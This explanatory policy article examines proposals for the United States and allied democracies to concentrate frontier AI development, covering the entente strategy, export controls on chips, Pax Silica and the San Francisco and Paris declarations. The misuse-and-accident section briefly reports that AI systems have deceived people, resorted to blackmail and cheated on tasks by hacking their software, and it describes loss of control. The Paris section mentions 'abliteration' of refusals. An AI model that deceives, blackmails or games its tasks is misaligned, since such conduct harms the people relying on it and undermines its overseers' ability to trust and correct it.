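# Concentrating AI development among allied democracies and its effect on misuse and accidents

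## What does it mean to concentrate AI development among allied democracies?

Concentrating AI development among allied democracies is a proposal for the United States and friendly states, most of them democracies, to develop the most capable AI systems first. They would share chips and safety rules and keep the chips and the strongest models away from rivals, above all China. Supporters include the head of a leading AI company, a former chief executive of Google and several former American officials. They expect the plan to reduce deliberate harm, accidents from rushed systems, and the spread of AI to governments that would use it to watch and silence their citizens. Critics say it would start a dangerous race, shut out most of the world and place a lot of trust in the participating governments and companies.

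The proposal concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was one in January 2026, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) counted the company's models among the most advanced in the world. Building a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Most compute comes from specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100, and a large training run uses many thousands of them at once. Only a few countries can make such chips, so nearly every version of the proposal starts with chips.

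### The entente strategy

The best-known statement of the idea comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about the good that AI could do. He called the idea the "entente strategy" and presented it as his current guess at the best approach. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. He wanted the coalition to gain a clear advantage but acknowledged that it might be only temporary.

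The coalition would use that advantage to build military superiority with AI, which Amodei called the stick. It would also offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy, which he called the carrot. He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower launched in 1953 to help other countries with civilian nuclear technology if they gave up military uses. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting too than competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have no serious competitor.

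In that passage, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting democracies ahead. Authoritarian states could otherwise overpower them, and democracies with the lead could prevent human-rights abuses inside authoritarian states. He did not discuss accidents there. His company, Anthropic, builds frontier models and has a commercial interest in a policy that holds back its Chinese competitors.

Amodei said in a footnote that the name was the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation, which would lay out roughly the same strategy. RAND does not seem to have published a paper under that title since. In diplomacy, an entente is looser than an alliance because the partners lean towards helping one another but make no firm promise to fight. *Entente versus Alliance*, a formal study of how states choose between the two, suggests that an entente can work better against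 a powerful threat because it deters the enemy without dragging each partner into the others' wars. Partners of very unequal strength may disagree about which of the two they want, and any coalition that includes the United States will have such partners.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* uses the word "entente" in nearly the opposite sense. It describes an exercise in which participants advised the US government after a firm had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. The participants who worried most about safety were ready to sacrifice absolute advantage over China to reach an entente. RAND authors Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, rather than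 on winning.

The argument that a lead makes AI safer comes more from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the OpenAI team that worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. In June 2024, four months before Amodei's essay, he published a book-length series called *Situational Awareness*. One chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, contains most of the argument that others have since repeated. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would bring a decisive military advantage. He thought China could still compete by building more power plants and data centres than the United States and by stealing American algorithms. An American-led alliance therefore needed a comfortable lead, partly so that it could slow down when necessary for safety. He considered a safety treaty before that point fanciful because each side would be too tempted to break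 it. Once the United States had clearly won, it would offer China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and China would accept nonproliferation and safety norms in return. He too had money at stake, as Lawfare reported that he was raising an investment fund based on the same thesis.

In December 2024 the Hoover Institution published a more cautious paper, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), which took no position on how near or how dangerous AGI is. It was still hard to ignore, because Zelikow's co-authors were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (president of the Carnegie Endowment), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Jason Matheny (president of RAND). The paper called for the United States and its allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI, but the first job it proposed was defensive. Governments and companies would set up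 a "base camp" to find out what the worst actors could do with the most advanced models, and to prepare countermeasures. Some of this work would involve building models designed to do terrible harm, to learn how to recognise and stop them. The paper left open whether governments should then push for the "summit", AGI itself.

### Three versions of the proposal

People who say that democracies should lead in AI can mean quite different arrangements, and they often switch between them, sometimes within a page.

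In the simplest version, the United States leads and its allies contribute chips, manufacturing equipment and diplomatic support. American companies build the models, largely in the United States. Aschenbrenner's position is closest to this version. He wrote that the United States must lead and use its lead to enforce safety norms on everyone else. Allies have a say to the extent that the US government chooses to listen or needs something they make.

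A second version is a coalition of states with common rules. Companies stay private and national, but the member governments agree on matters such as who may buy advanced chips and how to test a model for danger. Zelikow and colleagues sketched this as a set of circles:

- A small circle would do the secret defence work. It would grow out of the British and American AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that had begun testing frontier models, and it would not automatically take in every member of an existing intelligence alliance.
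- A larger circle would bring together the states that supply AI hardware. In one design that the authors thought worth considering, though they did not endorse it, the leading AI producers would share the benefits of safe systems with countries that accepted safeguards on their own AI work. Export controls, which are legal limits on selling technology to named countries or buyers, might enforce the bargain.
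- The widest circle would exchange scientific findings and include China. The authors would even have welcomed China into a broader suppliers' group if it set up a safety institute of its own.

They left the regulation of companies to national governments and did not propose a common regulator. Amodei's 2024 plan probably belongs with this second version too, although he said little about what rules the members would share. In a January 2026 essay, he returned to the idea of a coalition of the United States and its democratic allies. Pax Silica, a US-led grouping launched in December 2025, overlaps with that idea on supply chains.

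The most ambitious version is a joint development project, in which members pool money, researchers and compute to build the strongest models together. *AGI as National Security*, an unsigned set of notes on Aschenbrenner's series, describes his version. In it, the companies "voluntarily" merge into a national effort, Congress pays for it, and a democratic coalition forms on the model of the Quebec Agreement, the wartime pact under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Zelikow and colleagues recall that the British-American nuclear partnership later broke down before the two governments repaired it.

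The form of concentration affects what the proposal could achieve. The United States could hold a long lead without sharing any safety rules with other countries. A coalition with strict common rules could still contain half a dozen companies racing to build the next model. Only a joint project reduces the number of frontier developers by design, but it also requires members to give up the most control.

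### Lead, misuse and accident

A lead is the gap between the two sides' best models, usually measured in months. In 2024, Aschenbrenner gave the example of Yi-Large, a Chinese model that seemed roughly as good as OpenAI's GPT-4 but had arrived more than a year later. By that measure, the American lead was a little over a year. Other measures, such as the number of advanced chips each side owns, can give a different result.

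The side that is behind can catch up without discovering anything new, either by stealing a model or by starting from an open-weight model. The developer of an open-weight model has published its trained parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) for anyone to download. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is an example, and Zelikow and colleagues noted in 2024 that Hunyuan-Large, from the Chinese company Tencent, beat it on a broad range of tests.

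Another route is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. A company might ask a competitor's chatbot a million questions, collect the answers and train its own model to give similar ones. The copy may fall short of the original, but making it costs much less than working everything out alone and doesn't require access to the original's parameters.

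Publishing a model's parameters affects safety as well as the democracies' lead. Zelikow and colleagues pointed out that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and retrain it on malicious data. When users can reach a model only through the developer's service, the developer has a chance to notice abuse and stop it.

Misuse is harm that a person, group or state causes on purpose with an AI system. Aschenbrenner gives the example of North Korea, which already has a biological weapons programme, using advanced AI to engineer pathogens that its own scientists could not. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei divides misuse by who does it and why. Terrorists and other rogue actors might use AI to cause destruction. Governments and other powerful organisations might use it to seize power or make their power permanent, which includes using AI for repression. Amodei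 considers the second kind substantially more worrying.

An accident is harm that neither the developer nor the user intended. Amodei writes that AI systems have already deceived people, resorted to blackmail and cheated on tasks by hacking the software they were working in. If an AI agent cheated this way on a hospital's live computer system and brought it down, that would be an accident because nobody intended it. The extreme case is loss of control, when a system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop or correct. Misuse and accidents need different remedies, because restricting who has access to a model does not stop it from misbehaving when legitimate users run it.

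### The chain of claims

With these terms in place, the argument for the coalition comes down to four claims.

1. **A coalition can keep a lead.** Zelikow and colleagues observe that the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel dominate the hardware supply chains outside China. If those governments act together they can deny rivals the chips and tools for frontier AI. Aschenbrenner adds a condition: the companies must also guard their models and methods, or China will simply take them.
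2. **A lead leaves time for safety.** A developer with nobody close behind can delay a model, or move compute from making it stronger to making it safer, without handing victory to a rival. Here the argument bears on accidents.
3. **Fewer holders mean less misuse.** When a small number of well-guarded developers control the strongest models, terrorists and hostile states have to make do with weaker ones, or go through a service that can refuse them. Aschenbrenner's pattern for this is nuclear nonproliferation.
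4. **Democratic holders will not export repression.** Amodei fears that AI-enabled totalitarianism may become the default in China and in the autocracies that buy its surveillance technology. A coalition that was well ahead, he argues, could contain such states and limit the abuse. The argument takes for granted that suppliers in democracies would not sell the same tools to the same customers.

The claims about time and about the number of holders both depend on the coalition getting ahead, but one could be true without the other. Someone could be confident that export controls work and still doubt that any company would use its lead to be more cautious. The coalition also has to scale quickly to gain its lead and then be willing to use it up by slowing down, at a point that nobody has specified.

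### The main objections

One objection concerns racing, in which each side moves faster or takes more risk because it fears the other will get there first. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argued in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that the entente strategy would push China to race too, and that both sides would lose if either built the AI they were racing toward before anyone knew how to control it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists use the supposed arms race as a pretext for abandoning the safety thresholds established in the nuclear age. If either is right, seeking a lead uses up the time for safety work that the lead was meant to provide.

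Most countries make neither frontier models nor the chips behind them, so under a coalition they would receive AI on terms that others had set. Amodei's answer is to promise a share of the benefits to any country that backs the coalition. Critics think this would leave those countries dependent on it. *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that states can manage dependence but not escape it, by building up national capacity and helping to shape how countries cooperate. Even Zelikow and colleagues, who favour a coalition, thought it premature and unwise to formalise a division between "haves" and "have nots", since the supposed haves had not yet worked out their own principles.

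The last objection is that the proposal trusts its members too much. Current Affairs, a magazine of politics and culture, attacked Amodei for a simplistic picture of good democracies against bad autocracies, and for handing a dangerous technology to the American military under a president the magazine considers an imperialist. Amodei partly agrees. His 2026 list of the actors he worries about, in order of severity, puts the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies that are competitive in AI second, non-democratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies, including his own, fourth. He argues that democracies have relied on safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own citizens, that those safeguards are eroding in some places, and that AI tools need so few people to operate that a government could get around the safeguards that remain. He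 would still arm democracies with AI, within limits, but would forbid them outright to use it for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda.

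## What would such a coalition do, and what has been agreed so far?

The 2024 essay that introduced the entente strategy left members' duties vague. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, supplied many of the missing details by proposing six functions for a coalition of democracies: managing the AI supply chain, coordinating rules on AI's risks, sharing AI's benefits, mutual defence, rejecting AI-powered repression, and macroeconomic cooperation. Governments have signed several agreements that resemble parts of this plan, but mostly different countries signed the supply-chain and safety agreements.

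### Amodei's six functions

Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and work together to keep both from adversaries. Amodei wants the United States to expand and tighten its export controls, and other democracies to adopt similar ones. His concern is mostly military, since he thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Withholding chips helps with accidents only indirectly, through the lead it may give the coalition.

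Mutual defence would protect members against adversaries that acquire powerful AI anyway. Members would use AI to defend one another, including against attacks that use AI. Together they would produce enough drones and cyberdefences, provide enough computing power for classified work, and share intelligence collected with the help of AI. This arrangement would be closer to an alliance than to the looser entente proposed in 2024.

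Coordinating rules on risk is the only function aimed directly at accidents, and it also covers a good deal of misuse. It would extend to other countries the system that Amodei wants in the United States, which he models on the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency that certifies American aircraft. The main steps are:

- A government agency, or a private evaluator that the government authorises, would test every model above a set threshold of compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse.
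- The government could block a model's release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. This power would apply only to those four areas, with protections against political favouritism.
- Developers would have to guard their model weights (the trained parameters), regularly try to break through their own defences, and report serious incidents promptly.

Within the coalition, compatible standards would spare companies from preparing for a different test in every country, and regulators could learn from one another how to measure risks. Police and intelligence agencies would also work together to stop threats such as terrorists using AI to build a biological weapon. Amodei doesn't say whether one government's decision to block a model would bind the others. If it didn't, a company could take a rejected model to the member with the most lenient tests.

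To prevent repression, the coalition would limit what members' own governments may do. Amodei would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons in the United States. Courts, legislators and senior officers would oversee their use elsewhere, and a legal panel might have an off switch. He would stop agencies from buying personal data from brokers and analysing it in bulk. Anyone facing state action, such as a deportation order, would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. Other members would need similar safeguards, but Amodei doesn't say who would check for them or what would happen to a government that dropped them after joining.

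The remaining two functions have less to do with safety. Members would use trade and regulatory policy to spread AI's economic benefits faster, and would work together to bring them to developing countries. Amodei's example is medicine, where a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. Countries with harmonised rules could test and approve AI-enabled drugs sooner. Members would also cooperate on macroeconomic policy, coordinating income support and job protection, because an employment crisis in one country can spread to others.

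Shared benefits still matter indirectly, because they give countries a reason to join. The coalition would start with democracies that already have similar values, then admit less aligned countries willing to meet its standards. Ideally, every country would eventually join, and each member would keep full authority over its own affairs.

Deciding whom to admit will be difficult. A country with cheap energy, a lot of capital or important minerals is valuable early on, when the coalition is trying to secure its supply chain, but its government may be the kind that the rule on repression is meant to keep out. The coalition will find it harder to insist on its standards the more it needs such a country.

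### Chips for Peace and the single-project debate

Cullen O'Keefe, a legal scholar who works on AI, had proposed a more limited agreement in *Chips for Peace* (2024), under which the United States and its allies would make three commitments. They would regulate their own frontier developers to reduce risks to public safety and global security. They would share the benefits of safe frontier AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also coordinate to stop outsiders from undercutting the first two commitments, using export controls on AI chips and other tools. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, a precedent Amodei also used.

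The two plans overlap a lot, but they use chip controls for different purposes. In O'Keefe's plan, the controls protect the safety rules and the sharing of benefits. A government that denied chips to China while leaving its own developers unregulated would be carrying out only part of that plan. Amodei also wants the controls in order to win a military contest, and he would find them useful even without shared safety rules. Anthropic campaigned for export controls well before it asked for binding tests of its own models.

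Neither plan requires the members to build AI together. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, considered that more ambitious option in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024). They compared a single, government-backed project with several competing ones, mainly in terms of racing, the security of model weights and the concentration of power.

A merger would end the race among Western companies. A single project with a comfortable lead could pause without worrying that another American company would overtake it. But China might respond to a national project by speeding up. It's also unclear whether a merger would lengthen the lead. The project could pool the companies' chips, but it would lose the pressure of competition and might become as slow as a government.

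It is also hard to predict whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer copies of the weights to guard and could get more help from the state's security agencies. But it would be an obvious target, so foreign intelligence services would probably try harder to break in, and might start earlier, than they would against several companies of uncertain importance.

For Hadshar and Davidson, the strongest argument against merging was that it would concentrate power. If one project had the only frontier models, nobody outside it would have comparable systems to expose or resist abuse by the people running it. With several projects, companies can compete for users and staff, and the government can regulate them from outside. Hadshar and Davidson leaned tentatively towards keeping several projects, and thought it more useful to improve whichever arrangement came about than to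 push for a merger.

Amodei has a related worry that it may not be safe to entrust AI entirely to either governments or companies. His coalition would keep its developers separate, so they would continue to race one another. Export controls on China do not address that race, but binding tests might if every serious competitor had to pass them.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is the closest that governments have come to setting up Amodei's supply-chain function. The United States launched it in Washington in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. LatestLY's *US Forms Pax Silica with Allies Central to Global AI* (2025) lists the United Kingdom as a founding signatory too, but the American broadcaster VOA does not.

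The founding agreement covers nearly the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. LatestLY reported that the participants intended to set up joint ventures, invest together, and protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern". The State Department described the initiative as a partnership that was not meant to isolate others.

Pax Silica grew quickly. India, Finland and Sweden had already joined before a summit in Washington in June 2026. At the summit, the European Union joined along with three of its members (the Netherlands, Germany and Greece), five Latin American countries (Panama, El Salvador, Costa Rica, Chile and Argentina) and Kazakhstan, according to Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*. Jacob Helberg, the American under-secretary of state who runs the initiative, put the total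 at 24, according to Tao (2026), *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. The European Commission, the EU's executive, confirmed that the declaration was a political statement without legal force.

On 15 November 2026, ten participants signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the declaration in full. The signatories agreed on two kinds of things that need protection:

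- Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge that are essential to AI supply chains. A technology counts as sensitive if hostile actors could gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage from it, or undue economic leverage. It also counts if its unauthorised transfer or misuse could seriously threaten the signatories' economies or national security.
- Critical infrastructure includes the ports, energy systems, communications networks and digital platforms on which those supply chains depend.

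The signatories described the protection of both as a "shared endeavor" and resolved to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption in key sectors, supply-chain cooperation, "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs", and security and resilience. Most of the text uses the Trump administration's preferred term, "super intelligence", and a footnote explains that for some participants this means artificial intelligence.

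The declaration imposes very little on its signatories. They reaffirm cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies", so each government keeps its own export rules. The Italian technology news site Key4biz, in *Pax Silica USA e "dichiarazione di San Francisco"*, describes it as a non-binding political agreement that provides no money, starts no new factories and divides no production capacity among the signatories. Outlook India reports that the signatories agreed to draw up a joint list of technologies to protect against Chinese influence. The declaration contains no such list and does not mention China, but China still objected to closed groupings in AI.

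It is not a safety agreement either. Signatories take on no duty to test a model, report an accident or delay a release, and the word "misuse" appears only once, in the definition of a sensitive technology. Stopping chip smuggling may put Chinese laboratories further behind, but it does not make American models more reliable. The working group on security and resilience could perhaps take up model safety. The one on pro-innovation policy may work against it, as the EU feared that this group would be used to put pressure on European rules, including those on AI.

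Key4biz's *Pax Silica, l'UE frena l'ampliamento del patto voluto dagli USA* describes several European objections to the American draft, including that one. Some governments wanted objective criteria for what counted as sensitive, because vague definitions would let Washington introduce restrictions and ask its allies to follow. They were thinking of the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in 2025 and which would have limited several EU members' access to the most advanced AI chips. The Trump administration withdrew it before it took effect. The Commission also asked for a note saying that "super intelligence" meant artificial intelligence in the EU. The signed text has a similar footnote, but its definitions are still broad.

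On 11 November, EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate, but the signing went ahead four days later without the Commission. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign the following week, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Turkish broadcaster Anews. None of the four seems to have announced by early December that it had signed, so the number of confirmed signatories remains ten.

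The leaders of Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands signed a different declaration on 2 December. Dagens PS's *Kristersson och Ericssons vd skrev under AI-upprop i Paris* reports that they joined the leaders of France, Finland and Croatia, and the heads of eight large companies, in a call for European leadership in technology. The companies want to make Europe less dependent on the United States and China. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, complained at the same meeting in Paris that both countries had restricted access to advanced technologies. Some of the allies that Amodei would recruit evidently see American control of the supply chain as a risk in itself.

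The disagreement extends to coordinated controls, the most concrete part of Amodei's plan. He praised the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, as a good first step towards them. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that the bill would further restrict what ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, can sell and service in China. The Dutch and French governments strongly oppose it. The Netherlands has thus joined Pax Silica but is resisting a control that Amodei would want coalition members to adopt.

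### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, six days before the San Francisco signing, leaders representing another group of governments signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which the Dutch government published the next day. The group comprised nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

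Only Japan and the United Kingdom signed both declarations. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, is missing from the Paris list, and so are Google, Meta and xAI. The United States did discuss AI safety with China that month. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that officials from the two countries planned to work out how to warn each other of AI safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

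The Paris text is much closer to Amodei's rules on risk than anything in Pax Silica is. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test methods and results. A government without its own testing laboratory could then see what others had found.

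Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks and, where appropriate, to support independent evaluation. They also committed to mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. This goes further than the power to block a release in Amodei's plan, because a model can cause an accident inside the company before its release. The signatories acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a method of removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but wanted to preserve the benefits of open-weight models. Policymakers promised to provide confidential channels for employees to raise concerns.

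Many of these commitments are soft. On serious incidents, the signatories only recognised the value of aligning their reporting systems and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Government.nl classes the declaration as a diplomatic statement, and the declaration contains no deadline or penalty. Developers committed to strict compliance with safety standards, but national authorities set or recognise those standards, so a developer's obligations depend on where it operates.

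The declaration also isn't a plan for gaining a lead in AI. Its signatories want AI to be "widely available to all", and it doesn't mention denying chips to anyone. A country could carry out every commitment in it without joining a bloc against China.

### Joint testing by the national institutes

The Paris signatories wanted to build on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network brings together the government bodies that test advanced models, and it first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The United States was a founding member, along with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

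The network's joint tests have been fairly modest trials of testing methods. In the first, in 2024, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make up answers about a text it was given. They found that apparently minor differences in how each institute ran a test could change the results. A later exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The topics included leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

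This is useful groundwork for Amodei's compatible standards. If two institutes score the same model differently, their governments will have trouble agreeing on which models are too dangerous to release. But the network is a forum for scientists and has no power to block a model or make a developer hand one over.

Its work and the two sets of agreements match the six functions very unevenly:

| Function | Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration | Paris Declaration | Institutes' network |
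|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Main subject; each state keeps its own export rules | Not covered | Not covered |
| Rules on risk | A possible topic for one working group | Main subject; no penalties | Shared testing methods |
| Shared benefits | Joint investment and help with adoption, mostly among participants | Shared evaluation findings and a general aim of wide access | Test methods that other countries can use |
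| Mutual defence | Protection of supply chains and infrastructure only | Warnings about serious incidents only | Not covered |
| Rejection of repression | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Macroeconomic cooperation | Responses to economic coercion, but no employment policy | Not covered | Not covered |

The empty row on repression is the most awkward gap for a plan that began as a coalition of democracies. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration, and Kazakhstan belongs to Pax Silica. None of the three had to accept limits on domestic surveillance or on autonomous weapons at home to join.

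## Can a coalition keep its rivals behind?

The United States and its allies have far more compute than China, mainly because they control the factories and machines that make advanced chips. Their lead in models is much smaller, probably several months. To extend that lead to a year or two, a coalition would have to coordinate its controls and stop chips and models from leaking.

### Why denial needs allies

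No country makes advanced AI chips alone. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. The most precise ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory to feed it data quickly, and most of that comes from South Korea.

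| Step | Main allied suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and AMD (United States) | Huawei designs its own AI chips |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon (Japan) | No EUV machines; relies on older imported ones |
| Etching, deposition and measurement | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Uses foreign tools in its advanced plants |
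| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Cannot yet make it at scale |
| Manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | SMIC makes less advanced chips on imported machines |

If one supplier country keeps selling, the others' restrictions may achieve very little. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC makes its 7-nanometre chips on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines from ASML and Nikon. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, China has no domestic equivalent for volume production. Losing these machines would therefore hurt SMIC, but an American ban that covered only American tools would leave them running.

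Maintenance is a similar problem. In mid-2026, ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* described a gap between American rules and those of the Netherlands and Japan. American toolmakers could not service equipment in China's advanced plants, but ASML and Tokyo Electron could, including types of equipment they could no longer sell there. The American companies lost the business, and the plants kept much of their equipment working.

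Finished parts can reach rivals too. In December 2025, John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about recent improvements in Huawei's chips. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reported that he attributed them to a chip Huawei had used shell companies to obtain illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers. He expected Huawei's next chip to be worse because it would depend on Chinese factories alone. Moolenaar strongly supports export controls, but if he is right, two of the coalition's most important suppliers helped Huawei unintentionally.

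The United States can pressure allies by claiming jurisdiction over foreign goods made with American technology. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a December 2024 rule that extended this claim to more foreign-made items and added controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment. The United States can therefore close some gaps without an ally's consent, though this differs greatly from the voluntary coordination that Amodei describes.

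### What the United States allows

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia soon designed the H800 to fit the rules. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that the first limits applied to a combination of computing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. The H800 complied by exchanging data more slowly. Developers found ways to train models on it anyway, and Washington closed the loophole in 2023.

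The Trump administration relaxed the controls in January 2026, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The Bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, had presumed that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200. It now considers them case by case. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States still bars from China along with the newer Rubin. To get a licence, an exporter has to show that:

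- the chip's total processing performance, a standard measure of computing power, is below 21,000, and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second;
- the sale will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need;
- shipments of that chip to China and Macau will be no more than half of shipments for use in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory will check the chips before export;
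- the buyer will screen its own customers so that unauthorised users cannot rent the chips.

China could buy one H200 for every two that American customers bought. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million, according to congressional records reported in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. It approved 150,000 for Tencent alone, although the Pentagon lists Tencent as a Chinese military company.

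Far fewer chips reached China, partly because Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. For much of 2026, Beijing seems to have done more than Washington to keep H200s out of China.

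Nvidia then stopped the sales itself, without giving a reason. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reported that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, about 2% of its revenue. The licensing policy is still in place, so sales could resume if Nvidia and Beijing both changed their minds.

Congress may soon write stricter rules into law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to add three bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but had not yet voted on this one.

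- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. An earlier draft would have made the sales ban permanent, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- The MATCH Act, which the Dutch government opposes, would cover Japanese equipment as well as ASML's. American officials would first negotiate with allies, then impose controls on foreign companies. The April text set a deadline of 150 days for this. Lawmakers have since softened the part on maintenance, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban.
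- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location of exported chips or monitor the buyer's inventory.

As Eastland describes it, the OVERWATCH ban covers chips starting one generation above the H200. It would temporarily stop a president from allowing Blackwell sales, but it might leave the January policy on H200s in place.

### How large the lead is

Much of the case that controls work appears in *2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026. The company, which has a commercial stake in the question, argues that American and allied controls have already held China back and that closing the remaining loopholes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier AI.

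Anthropic's paper cites a forecast that the chips Huawei produces will have 4% of the total processing performance of Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. The forecast comes from an analysis of the two companies' product roadmaps, which the paper doesn't name in the text. It compares two companies rather than two countries, so it leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and the American chips that Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle. It also leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips, which would increase the American advantage.

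A cruder comparison from 2025 supports the same conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* estimated that SMIC would make about 200,000 AI processors for Huawei that year, assuming its output stayed the same as in 2024, while American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million.

Anthropic's other main figure is that the United States could have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightens its controls. Anthropic credits this to "one study", which it also doesn't name. This figure is probably the more useful of the two because it compares the compute each side can use, whoever made the chips.

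Chinese companies have given some of the better evidence that the controls hurt. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of access to American chips "huge, really huge". Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said a November rule on rented chips "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Both executives want to buy more chips, but they also have reasons not to tell investors that their companies are struggling.

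The lead in models is much smaller. Anthropic estimates it at several months or more, but acknowledges that the estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

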